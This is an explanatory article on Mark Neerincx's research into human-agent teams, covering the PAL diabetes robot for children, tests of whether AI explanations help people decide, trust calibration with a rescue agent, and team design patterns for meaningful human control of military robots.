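# Mark Neerincx on hybrid intelligence and meaningful human control of AI

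## Mark Neerincx and the idea of hybrid intelligence

Mark Neerincx is professor of human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. Neerincx studies how people and AI systems can work as teams, in settings from children's hospitals to naval ships, and how the people in those teams can keep responsibility for morally significant decisions. In this field, an *agent* is an AI program or robot that perceives a situation and acts in it with some independence. A *human-agent team* is one or more people and one or more agents working together over time towards a shared goal. Most of the research is joint work with groups at TNO, Delft and other universities, and the ideas are as much theirs as Neerincx's.

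The research statement on TNO's *Mark Neerincx* page starts from the premise that agents process information and reach decisions in fundamentally different ways from people, which creates both opportunities and risks when the two work together. Neerincx gives examples in an undated lecture, *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of Human-Agent Partnerships*. Anyone can copy software without limit, and the time a computation takes does not change its course. Human thinking depends on body chemistry, emotion and the timing of signals in the brain. People can also think about their own thinking, and the lecture leaves open whether AI can.

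The TNO statement therefore calls for agents that can reason about their own reasoning and learning, and that fit the needs of particular people and groups. It also calls for lifelong *co-learning*, in which a person and an agent adapt to each other while they work together. These ambitions grew out of the much simpler engineering problem of what to do when an operator is overloaded.

### From overloaded operators to electronic partners

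Engineers used to measure an operator's workload by the percentage of time the operator was occupied. In *Cognitive Task Load Analysis*, Neerincx kept that measure and added two more. The first is the level of information processing, which is low for a routine response to a familiar alarm and high for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. The second is the number of task-set switches, or how often the operator has to drop one group of tasks and pick up another. Experiments showed that each added factor affected performance and mental effort, so two operators who are occupied for the same percentage of time can be under very different strain.

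*Cognitive task load analysis* proposes that designers use the model in two ways, to reallocate tasks and to design cognitive support. When the load on an operator is too high, a system can move some tasks to a colleague or to the computer. It can also keep the tasks with the operator but make them easier, for instance by offering a ready procedure where the operator would otherwise reason from scratch. Either remedy should also help against cognitive lock-up, the tendency to stay with one problem while another gets worse. An operator in this state who notices a second fire still finishes dealing with the first before turning to it.

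Neerincx led several projects for the Royal Netherlands Navy on this kind of adaptive task allocation, according to TU Delft's *Prof. Dr. Mark Neerincx*. Later experiments with firefighting robots also passed decisions between machine and person during a task, but the trigger was the moral weight of the decision rather than workload.

Work on space flight shifted Neerincx's research from support tools towards partners. Messages from Earth take too long to reach astronauts on the way to Mars, so the crew and its machines have to handle emergencies themselves. For the European Space Agency, Neerincx led the Mission Execution Crew Assistant programme (MECA), which designed personal "ePartners", electronic partners that help a crew assess a situation, choose a course of action and guard against failures. *Improving crew support methods in human-machine teams for long-durations missions* reports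 that crew members generally found the support functions useful, but that content, personalisation, usability and attractiveness needed work before crews would accept the system or perform much better with it. Two groups with different cultural and social backgrounds also differed in how readily their members expressed changes in their emotional state, so an ePartner that relies on such reports would have to adapt to its crew.

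### Building a partner step by step: the PAL robot

MECA also produced a design method, which TU Delft's *Socio-Cognitive Engineering* traces to the space agency's request for a sound list of requirements. Neerincx first called it situated cognitive engineering. "Cognitive" referred to a tradition, dating from the 1980s, of bringing psychology into the design of machines. The method was "situated" because designers had to write down the circumstances in which each design choice should hold. As robots and conversational agents began to change how people relate to machines and to one another, the researchers made teamwork central to the method and renamed it socio-cognitive engineering.

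Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management*, describe the method in three parts. Designers begin with a foundation, which covers the demands of the work, psychological knowledge about the people who do it, and what the technology can do. From this they derive a specification, which states what the system shall do (a function), when it shall do it (a use case) and what benefit this should bring (a claim). In the evaluation, designers test the claim as a hypothesis, using a prototype or a simulation. They then revise the foundation and the specification and repeat the process.

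The worked example is PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), a four-year European project for children aged 7 to 14 with type 1 diabetes. These children have to check their blood glucose at least four times a day, count carbohydrates before every meal and work out their insulin. Parents do much of this at first. Blood glucose control tends to worsen in puberty, when children take over these tasks and few are well prepared. PAL was meant to teach them earlier, through a small humanoid robot in hospitals and at diabetes camps and an animated avatar of the robot on a tablet at home. The project built on ALIZ-E, an earlier European project in which robots joined children in educational activities such as a diary, a quiz and a sorting game.

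One strand of PAL illustrates the method. Its foundation was self-determination theory, a psychological theory which holds that people form lasting habits with the help of three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of being close to others). To support relatedness, the designers specified a function in which the robot tells the child things about itself and invites the child to do the same. The claim was that the child would bond with the robot and its avatar. It drew on another psychological theory, which holds that relationships deepen through mutual disclosure.

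The researchers then tested the function alone, with 11 children at home for about two weeks. Children who disclosed more felt more related to the agent at the end, and children who felt more related used the system better. The sample was small and the finding only a correlation, so the researchers could not tell whether disclosure created the bond or whether children who already liked the agent talked to it more. The team nevertheless built the function into the full system and tested that system with 35 children for three to four months. The children bonded with the robot and avatar and increasingly saw them as buddies. Despite this bond, most of them stopped using the app some weeks into the study because it offered too little that was new.

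The last round was a randomised trial with 49 children in Italy and the Netherlands, which compared three months of PAL with ordinary care. Children with PAL gained more knowledge about diabetes (p = 0.05, the usual significance threshold), rated their self-care higher and reported a better diabetes-related quality of life. The trial found no effect on parents' stress or blood glucose regulation. Neerincx and colleagues nonetheless answer "positively" the question of whether the partnership improves diabetes control and well-being. The data support this answer for well-being but not for control in the medical sense, and in the later lecture Neerincx puts a question mark beside healthier glucose levels.

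PAL's designers also had to settle a conflict between privacy and safety. Children may not want the robot to pass on what they confide in it, but some of this bears on their health. The designers dealt with this through agreements, which are explicit rules about what the system may, must or must not share. By default, PAL could use the child's data itself but could not share them with parents or clinicians, and the people involved could change that. However, the system always informed the parent and the health professional of a dangerous glucose level. People thus decided between privacy and safety in advance, and the robot only carried out their decision. This idea is much more prominent in the later work on military robots.

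Other health research at Delft went in the same direction, including Myrthe Tielman's virtual agent for the therapy of post-traumatic stress disorder.

It is harder to say how much co-learning took place in these projects. PAL estimated what each child knew and chose the next task accordingly. In an earlier arithmetic game that Neerincx describes, a robot adapted the difficulty to the child, and children chose to keep playing for longer in a free period. In both cases the robot adapts and the child learns too, but the studies measured the child's knowledge of diabetes or arithmetic. Showing co-learning in the full sense would also require evidence that people change how they work with the agent, and that the new way of working is better.

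### The research agenda and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

By 2020 a larger group of Dutch researchers, including Neerincx, called the aim of such partnerships *hybrid intelligence*. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which Neerincx wrote with 25 others, defines it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human intellect instead of replacing it and reaches goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone.

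The definition combines a value, that machines should extend what people can do, with a prediction, that people and machines together will outperform either alone. That prediction is stronger than the claim that people do better with a machine than without one. The PAL trial, for example, bears only on the weaker claim, because it compared children who had the robot with children who had ordinary care.

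Akata and colleagues divide the work into four challenges, each with its own list of open questions. One from each list gives the flavour:

- *Collaborative:* how can designers give an agent a working model of what its human partners believe and want, so that it can plan joint work with them?
- *Adaptive:* how can an agent cope with new users, tasks and surroundings without having to relearn everything each time?
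- *Responsible:* what is the best way to verify an agent's design and behaviour, so as to prove the ethical limits within which it acts?
- *Explainable:* how can researchers measure the quality and strength of an explanation?

The challenges conflict with one another. In the worst case, which Akata and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that keeps learning after its release may turn into something its designers never checked. They suggest limiting what it can learn and recording every change, so that people can trace why the system made a particular decision at a particular time. But a tightly constrained agent adapts less, and a complete record is of little use to a nurse or an officer unless somebody can turn it into an explanation.

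One of their scenarios shows the division of labour they have in mind. A robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukaemia through long stays in hospital. It answers simple questions about diet and the day's schedule, and sends medical questions to a member of staff, taking into account who knows the answer and who gets on well with the patient. It also monitors the patient's mood and advises the specialists on it. The staff still make the medical judgements, but the robot makes the non-trivial decision of which questions count as medical.

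The Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year Dutch research programme with 20 million euros from the national research council, NWO, supports this agenda. Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives the programme's aim as hybrid teams that perform better than people or computers separately. TU Delft reported that the programme initially brought together six universities, the two in Amsterdam and those in Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Leiden University gives its term as 2020 to 2029. Frank van Harmelen, the computer scientist who leads it, counted seven universities and 50 faculty members at the halfway point, in slides on TNO's website. They list a first cohort of 30 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, a second of 20 and 25 more to come. The ideas will probably spread mainly through these researchers. Neerincx takes part as a Delft professor and co-author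 of the agenda.

### Three views of AI, and the trouble with chess

In *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society*, Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) address why anyone should expect such teams to win by sorting the public debate about AI into three perspectives. Neerincx is again a co-author, this time mostly with TNO colleagues.

On the technology-centric view, AI will in time outperform people at everything. Human involvement will only slow decisions down or make them worse, and the great danger is a superintelligence that acts against human interests. On the human-centric view, AI is a tool with narrow abilities and no moral reasoning or empathy, so people should stay in control of it. The danger is that designers overlook people's social nature. On the collective view, intelligence lies in groups of people and machines, and improving their interaction increases it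 more than improving the individual components does. The danger is harm that nobody intends or oversees. Navigation apps are a mild example, because they disrupt local roads by sending every driver along a quick route.

Peeters and colleagues then test each view against applications of AI and find evidence for and against all three. They explain this by noting that each camp looks at different cases. Believers in the technology point to board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner, while sceptics point to traffic, conversation and hiring, where rules shift and people disagree about what counts as winning. The camps also look at different scales. A robot that explores a building alone seems fully autonomous when viewed by itself, but less so when one considers who sent it there and why.

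Chess complicates the case for hybrid intelligence because the advantage of combining human and computer there was temporary. Akata and colleagues list "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as one side, among the early successes of human-machine collaboration. Peeters and colleagues add that for some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, a person with a computer could still beat the best computer, but that programs now vastly outperform any human and any human-AI team.

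It may have been a phase elsewhere too. Both papers describe the AI of 2020. Akata and colleagues call such systems "idiots savants", expert in a very narrow range, and Peeters and colleagues observe that none of the systems they examined could do a whole task without people. Today's general-purpose models cover most fields of knowledge and finish many long tasks unaided. Such advances weaken the argument for teams that rests on what machines cannot do, but not the one that rests on responsibility. If a machine became the better judge of which casualty to treat first, someone would still have to answer for the choice, and people might still have good reason to want a human to make it.

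Peeters and colleagues draw design principles from all three views. They argue that designers should weigh goals from the three perspectives together, and keep doing so for as long as the product is in use, because both a learning system and the society around it change. The most concrete principle is that people and agents should be able to observe what the others are doing, predict what they will do next, get an explanation for it and redirect it. This should hold for the single AI system, the team and society. For a system that assesses loan applications, that could mean giving each rejected applicant a reason and, at the level of society, having journalists check whether the system discriminates against minorities. Peeters and colleagues don't specify who should enforce these principles.

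It also notes a need for validated patterns of interaction and teamwork that designers could reuse. Emma van Zoelen, Neerincx and others worked on such patterns in the 2023 conference paper *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*.

### Tool or teammate?

Many critics disagree with this research over the word "teammate". Peeters and colleagues describe a human-centric view, in which AI should support people and never act without them. Designers should give a system only as much autonomy as its job requires, because a limited system is easier to predict and control. Some would allow no autonomy in decisions over life and death. The Dutch peace organisation PAX holds that leaving such a decision to a machine means outsourcing morality. On the human-centric view, calling a machine a teammate invites people to trust it as they would a colleague and to share blame with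 it, although it cannot bear any blame.

Neerincx's own lecture contains some of the best evidence for the worry, from interviews by the researcher Julie Carpenter with American bomb-disposal personnel who had worked with robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. They gave the robots names and genders. They grieved when a robot was damaged, sometimes with something like a funeral, and asked for repairs instead of a replacement so that it would remain the same robot. On rare occasions soldiers put themselves in danger to protect one, which is a serious failure for a machine meant to keep them out of danger. But these were everyday field robots that no designer had set out to make into partners, and calling them tools would not have prevented the attachment.

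Peeters and colleagues reply that people and AI decide in different ways and have largely complementary abilities, so it makes little sense to treat them as rivals for the same job. They should be seen as members of a team, and designers should work on how the members coordinate. Unlike a hammer, an agent that acts for minutes or hours between instructions needs an account of what its user is trying to do, and the user needs to know what the agent is doing and how to stop it. "Teammate" here refers to these engineering requirements and does not give the machine moral standing.

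That answers part of the objection. The two sides want many of the same things, and Peeters and colleagues count minimal autonomy among the useful lessons of the human-centric view. Akata and colleagues even describe AI systems as "cognitive prostheses", which are tools, on the same page where they discuss how to promote machines from tools to partners. The reply does not settle whether people can keep the two senses of the word apart. A child who thinks of a robot as a buddy, or a soldier who mourns one, sees it as much more than something to coordinate with. Much then depends on whether an agent can show its partners when to rely on it and when to overrule it, and researchers usually propose explanations as a way it might do so.

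## Do an AI's explanations help people? Tests with diabetes advice

Explainable AI develops methods for AI systems to give people reasons for their output or behaviour. Researchers hope that people who know why a system recommends something can better judge when to follow it. For years, researchers produced such methods much faster than they tested them. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which Neerincx wrote with three other researchers, cites a review of 62 articles on explainable agents and robots. Almost all of the articles stressed that explanations meet a need users have, but 41% included no evaluation with users. *Evaluating XAI* tests two common kinds of explanation on people who had to make decisions with them.

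### What an explanation can contain

Neerincx's group distinguishes perceptual from cognitive explanations. A perceptual explanation concerns what the system detected. For example, a ship's warning system might explain that it expects the vessel to drift because the wind has changed. A cognitive explanation gives the agent's goals and beliefs. A health assistant that tells a child to eat vegetables might add that its goal is for the child to live healthily and that it believes the child eats too few vegetables.

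People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. A *contrastive* explanation answers "why this and not that?", and it can be short because it can leave out everything the two outcomes have in common. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a program can produce such an explanation for any system that sorts cases into classes. The program gathers cases, gives more weight to those that resemble the one being explained, and records how the system classifies them. It then trains a small decision tree, a branching series of conditions, to tell the alternative class from all the others. In that tree, it finds the branch that contains the case and the nearest branch that ends in the alternative. The conditions that separate the two branches form the explanation. On three standard data sets with 4 to 13 features each, the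 explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees closely matched the systems' own classifications.

No users took part in that test, and the printed example shows why testing with users matters. In the example, a user asks why the program classified an iris as a setosa and not a versicolor. The program answers that a versicolor would have petals at most 0.8 cm wide and sepals wider than 3.3 cm. But in the data set the setosas have the narrow petals, so the explanation is backwards. It still reads well, and someone who knows nothing about irises would have no reason to doubt it.

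### The insulin adviser

*Evaluating XAI* uses a fictitious system that helps a person with type 1 diabetes decide on insulin before a meal. It recommends a higher or lower dose than usual on the basis of factors such as planned exercise, alcohol, sleep and temperature. The researchers wrote the system's rules and its explanations by hand, so that the flaws of a particular algorithm would not affect the results. They illustrate the two styles with the advice to take a lower dose on a cold day:

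- *Rule-based:* The temperature is below 10 degrees, so the system recommends a lower dose. Above 30 degrees it would have recommended a normal one.
- *Example-based:* It is 8 degrees today. Yesterday it was 7 degrees, and the same advice proved correct. Two months ago it was 31 degrees, and a normal dose proved correct.

Both the rule and the examples are contrastive. The rule states the point at which the system's advice changes. The examples leave the user to work that out, but they show that the system has been right before. The researchers therefore expected rules to improve understanding and examples to be more persuasive.

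They ran two experiments, each with a different set of 45 people. The participants did not have diabetes and had to imagine they were patients. In each experiment, one group saw rules, one saw examples and one saw the advice with no explanation, so each group had only about 15 people.

The first experiment tested whether explanations helped people understand the system. Participants practised on 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new situations without it, predicted what the system would recommend and named the deciding factor. People who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the factor (p < 0.001), although the group without explanations already named it correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Examples did not help with this. Neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice. Most participants who had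 received explanations said afterwards that these were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. The explanation above, for instance, gives no reason why cold weather should call for less insulin.

The system in the second experiment was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were slightly off. For example, it took exercise into account only above 20 minutes, when the correct threshold was 17. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had chosen the right dose, so they could discover where the system went wrong. They then made 30 decisions while seeing its advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions (p = 0.19).

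Both groups that saw explanations followed the advice more often than the group that saw none. The effect of examples was strong (p < 0.001). The effect of rules was borderline (p = 0.049), and the researchers obtained it after excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect, but they counted how often people followed any advice, right or wrong, and give no separate figure for wrong advice. However, there were only two possible doses, so each extra piece of advice a person followed added a correct decision if the advice was right and a mistake if it was wrong. The groups with explanations followed more advice but got about as many decisions right as the group without, so the extra advice they followed must have been a fairly even mixture of good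 and bad.

Real patients might behave differently, since they know how their own bodies respond to insulin and have more to lose. The researchers also suspect that people need longer practice to learn from examples.

### Why it is not enough to ask users

Most studies that involve users ask them whether they are satisfied with an explanation, trust the system or feel that they understand it. *Evaluating XAI* compared such answers with what people could do. The group that saw rules rated its own understanding higher than the group without explanations. Across all participants, however, these ratings had practically no correlation with success at predicting the advice (r = −0.007, where 1 is perfect agreement) and no significant correlation with success at naming the decisive factor (r = 0.19). In the second experiment, people's belief that they could tell good advice from bad was an equally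 poor predictor of how many correct decisions they made. From the questionnaires alone, a designer would have concluded that rules help people understand the system and missed that people who saw rules still could not predict its advice.

Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues later found a similar result in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (2023), an online experiment with 60 people. They tested agents that adapted their explanations to the user's workload, performance or trust. The personalised explanations could raise satisfaction and trust but also lower performance.

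An explanation of why a system recommends something also leaves open how likely the advice is to be right. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, propose a confidence measure that users can follow, because it relies on experience with similar cases. The system keeps a memory of past cases for which the right answer is known. For a new piece of advice it picks out the most similar cases and divides them into those in which this advice would have been right and those in which it would have been wrong. Each case gets a weight *w*, which can be larger the more similar the case is. The confidence *C* is then

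*C* = (sum of *w* for the cases in favour − sum of *w* for the cases against) / (sum of *w* for all the selected cases)

and lies between −1 and +1. If ten past cases count equally, and eight support the advice while two contradict it, the confidence is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A user could easily mistake this for a 60% chance of being right, when in fact 80% of the similar cases support the advice. The proposed explanation avoids some of this confusion by also giving the number of cases on each side.

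In interviews, operators who keep ships in position with the help of an autopilot understood this measure better than two alternatives, but they preferred the score that a neural network produces for its own output. They thought estimating confidence in their line of work was difficult, so they expected a good measure to be complicated. In a separate online survey about a self-driving car, 40 people preferred a general summary of the car's past experience to a version that added a specific case in which its advice had been wrong, although drivers need to hear about such cases to know when to overrule the car.

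Users can still contribute a great deal if designers involve them before the system is built. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, did this for a system that supports doctors in diagnosing children. They analysed the medical setting, worked out with experienced paediatricians what the system should explain, and turned these requirements into design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. A pattern could specify, for instance, how a screen should present the findings that count against a suggested diagnosis. They then tested the patterns in a second user study. This method makes explanations more likely to address doctors' actual questions, but the insulin experiments are a reason to measure directly whether doctors also make better diagnoses.

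### Trust that matches the machine

If explanations can make people follow bad advice, the aim should be *trust calibration*, which means matching a person's trust in an agent to how reliable the agent is, rather than simply increasing trust. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020), which Neerincx co-wrote, treats calibration as a process that continues over the whole life of a team. Each interaction adds to or draws on a store of goodwill between the partners, which the paper calls relationship equity. A robot that has built up goodwill can make a mistake without ruining the relationship. The robot can try to repair trust that has fallen too low, for example with an apology or an explanation, and should dampen trust that is too high, for example by warning people about its limits.

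Ruben Verhagen, whose doctoral work Neerincx supervised, tested part of this process in an experiment reported in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026). Eighty people searched a simulated disaster area with an agent called RescueBot, clearing obstacles and carrying victims to safety. They were split into four groups that depended on the agent to different degrees for this work. Three times, RescueBot predicted rain and recommended either taking shelter or continuing. Its second recommendation was wrong, and it apologised and explained the error. Participants rated their trust in RescueBot from 1 to 5 after each episode.

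| How person and agent worked | Trust after first advice (right) | Trust after second (wrong) | Trust after third (right) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each had its own tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Acting together was optional but faster | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Acting together was required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

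Trust fell after the mistake in every group and then partly recovered. It remained significantly below its starting level only in the two groups with joint action. That was reasonable, because RescueBot had by then been right two times out of three. Trust also followed RescueBot's accuracy most closely in these groups, and Verhagen suggests that acting together helps people calibrate their trust.

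The evidence for this is still weak. Verhagen did not test whether the four correlations differ from one another, and the groups' trust did not differ significantly at any of the three points. A correlation shows only that trust rises and falls with accuracy, so someone who trusted RescueBot far too much throughout could still show a high correlation. Joint action also had no detectable effect on how often people followed the right advice and ignored the wrong advice, which calibration is supposed to improve.

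An earlier experiment in the thesis, with 72 people, tested whether the value of explanations depends on how much the partners need each other. RescueBot either stayed almost silent, reported what it was doing, reported what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to the situation. Each person did one task in which the work was divided and another in which the robot needed help because it could not carry badly injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. The experimenters paused the game at intervals and asked participants what the robot had done, where it was and what it would do next.

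When the work was divided, people with a silent robot answered 18% of these questions correctly. That rose to 42% when the robot reported its actions and 47% when it also gave reasons, so most of the gain came from the reports. When the robot needed help, people paid more attention anyway. Those with a silent robot answered 56% correctly, those who got reports 59% and those who got full explanations 71%. Only the last group did significantly better than the first. Explanations thus seemed to matter more when people depended on the robot. However, two of the eight questions in the second task were about what the robot could not do, which its explanations had covered. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect people remembering what the robot had told them rather than having a better general grasp of its behaviour.

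The robot's communication style did not significantly affect how well the teams performed in either task. People trusted a communicating robot more than a silent one, but their trust was not measurably higher when the robot gave reasons for its actions than when it only reported them.

### Do people and AI together outdo either alone?

The promise of hybrid intelligence is that people and AI together outperform either alone. The insulin and RescueBot experiments cannot test this, because none of them had people or the AI do the whole task alone for comparison.

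Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that did allow the comparison, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations fell short mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, and did better where they had to create something. They tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them tested systems much weaker than today's, but the results suggest that the stronger the AI, the harder it is for a person to improve on what it does alone.

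*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, fits that pattern. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Users often gave the models incomplete information and did not always adopt a correct suggestion.

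A defender of hybrid intelligence can reply that such failures are the reason for the research. The models contained the relevant knowledge and the users had the symptoms in front of them, but they failed to exchange this information, and better-designed cooperation might fix that. TNO also describes Neerincx's research as involving technologies that augment a team's capabilities "progressively", which implies that gains build up as the partners learn from each other. Most experiments pair people with an unfamiliar system for an hour or less, so their average result should not be treated as final, but the promised gains remain unproven. To demonstrate them, researchers would have to follow the same teams for months and compare them with the best current AI working alone.

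The other reply is the argument from responsibility, which can hold even if the team performs no better, but only if the person exercises real judgement. If an explanation mainly makes people more willing to agree, a human who signs off on the machine's advice is responsible for the decision but has little control over it.

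## Keeping people in control of military robots

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires that people stay in control of what an autonomous system does, and so remain morally responsible for it. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Schraagen examines this definition in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI. Critics feared that such weapons would lead to more war crimes, and that nobody would be responsible for the harm the weapons did.

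Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what meaningful human control meant. They drew on the philosophy of free will to propose two necessary conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

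A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a commander who wants to respect villagers' privacy sends a drone to film their village. If the drone cannot detect people, it will film a crowded market from low altitude and fail the tracking condition. It may still meet the tracing condition if the commander knew about this limitation and sent the drone anyway.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch, Neerincx and a fourth TNO colleague treat meaningful human control as a design problem in their chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They argue that control is shared by many people and depends on how people, machines and circumstances interact over a long period, rather than being a feature of a machine. They cite an analysis with 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack.

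### Who makes the moral decisions

The chapter defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical integrity, privacy or safety. Under meaningful human control, people, not machines, make all moral decisions and have enough time and information to do so. A self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in a dangerous situation does not meet this standard. The driver gets the blame for a design fault, a situation known as a "moral crumple zone".

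Machines may, however, carry out moral decisions that people have already made. Three naval examples show that this distinction is hard to apply. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision at launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, so people chose the type of target but not the individual ship. An unmanned vessel might have orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat, and much then depends on the criteria it uses. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

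They also write that the definition excludes any autonomous behaviour by a machine that influences the outcome of a moral decision. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that almost every AI system in defence raises moral issues. Their example is software that classifies contacts as friendly or hostile, which fires nothing itself, but an officer may later open fire because of its classification. Read strictly, the definition would rule out this software and most of the decision support that the chapter accepts elsewhere. It also conflicts with the tracking condition, since a machine needs some freedom to interpret changing facts in order to respond to them. A workable definition would have to allow machines some influence and specify how much.

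### Deciding in advance or on the spot

Armed forces have three reasons to want robots that can act alone. Radio contact may fail because the robot is in a tunnel or the enemy jams the signal. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. A swarm may contain more robots than there are people to steer them. In such cases, people have to make at least some of the moral decisions beforehand.

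The chapter calls this *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises. They exercise *realtime control* during the problem, for instance by taking over a robot's steering. Prior control gives people more time to think, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation. With realtime control they can know much more, but they may have only seconds to use it.

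The chapter describes a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters were firing at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers did not know whether civilians were inside. They could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The ethics of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate to the military aim. But van Diggelen and colleagues find that these principles offer little guidance when so much is uncertain. Nobody could have made the decision a week earlier, and soldiers under fire cannot deliberate for long.

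They recommend combining the two forms of control, so that people make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and use real-time control for last-minute changes. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes a similar combination, in which people delegate tasks in abstract terms and can still make adjustments during the operation.

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), a follow-up that Neerincx did not co-write, examines when prior control fails. Prior control requires "anticipatory awareness", the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations a robot may encounter. For example, an operator might plan a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession the operator did not foresee, the operator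 may lose control even though the drone follows its instructions exactly.

The three authors consider the Harpy, an existing weapon, controllable under the right conditions. It circles looking for a radar with a particular signature and attacks it without further human involvement. It searches for only two hours, so its operator only has to predict events that far ahead, and it is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. They reach the opposite conclusion about the small drones in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which find and kill people using a photograph. An operator could hardly predict what such a drone would do if people looked alike or bystanders surrounded the target. The difference between the two weapons is how well the operator can predict their behaviour, since both kill without a last human check.

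### One drone, four ways to divide the work

A *team design pattern* is a reusable description, in pictures and text, of how people and agents divide tasks. The pictures show people and machines lifting blocks that represent tasks, with arrows to show how the division changes over time. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, applied such patterns to moral decisions. Neerincx was a co-author. They hoped that a simple visual language would help researchers from different fields discuss the same proposal, and they gave four examples:

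| Pattern | Who notices the moral problem | Who decides | A main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The person, who also supervises the task | The person | The person has too much or too little to do and misses the problem |
| Supported decision | The person | The person, after the agent explains the situation | The explanation biases the person |
| Coactive decision | The agent, which alerts the person | The person, with the agent's help | The handover takes too long or biases the person |
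| Autonomous decision | The agent | The agent, using values it received from people | People cannot adequately specify their values |

In one of their examples of a supported decision, a surgeon steps in to treat a complication, and the surgical robot explains that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that goes against the patient's stated wishes. The explanation may stop the surgeon from acting on instinct, but it may also sway the surgeon too much, as explanations did in the insulin experiments. Van der Waa and colleagues considered the fully autonomous pattern impossible with 2020 technology.

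The 2023 chapter contains ten patterns, some of them simple building blocks. Four of the others offer different ways to control a surveillance drone that may come across civilians:

- *Pattern 5:* The drone flies low, as planned, and a person monitors what it observes. On seeing civilians, the person takes over and decides whether a thorough inspection or the civilians' privacy matters more.
- *Pattern 6:* Before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians. The drone then follows this rule by itself.
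- *Pattern 8:* A person sets the rule in advance but also makes the final decision during the flight, in light of the actual circumstances.
- *Pattern 10:* The drone recognises that the presence of civilians is morally sensitive and alerts a person, who decides what to do.

Pattern 5 keeps the decision with a person, but someone has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. Pattern 6 removes that burden, but the drone can follow the rule only if it recognises civilians, and a failure to do so may go unnoticed. Pattern 8 lets a person correct such a mistake, but only if the connection works and a well-informed person is available at the right moment.

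With Pattern 10, people don't have to watch the drone constantly, but if it misses a moral problem, no person gets to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the drone's role as a light form of moral agency, in which the machine only recognises when a situation is morally sensitive and people still make the decisions. Yet a drone that fails to raise the alarm influences the outcome, which their strict definition does not allow. They also stress that no pattern guarantees control by itself. The team or its organisation has to make sure, for instance, that a handover does not surprise anyone.

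### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

The chapter's case study was part of an exploratory project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The researchers chose a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. They gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. It carried no weapons, because the ministry did not envisage arming such robots.

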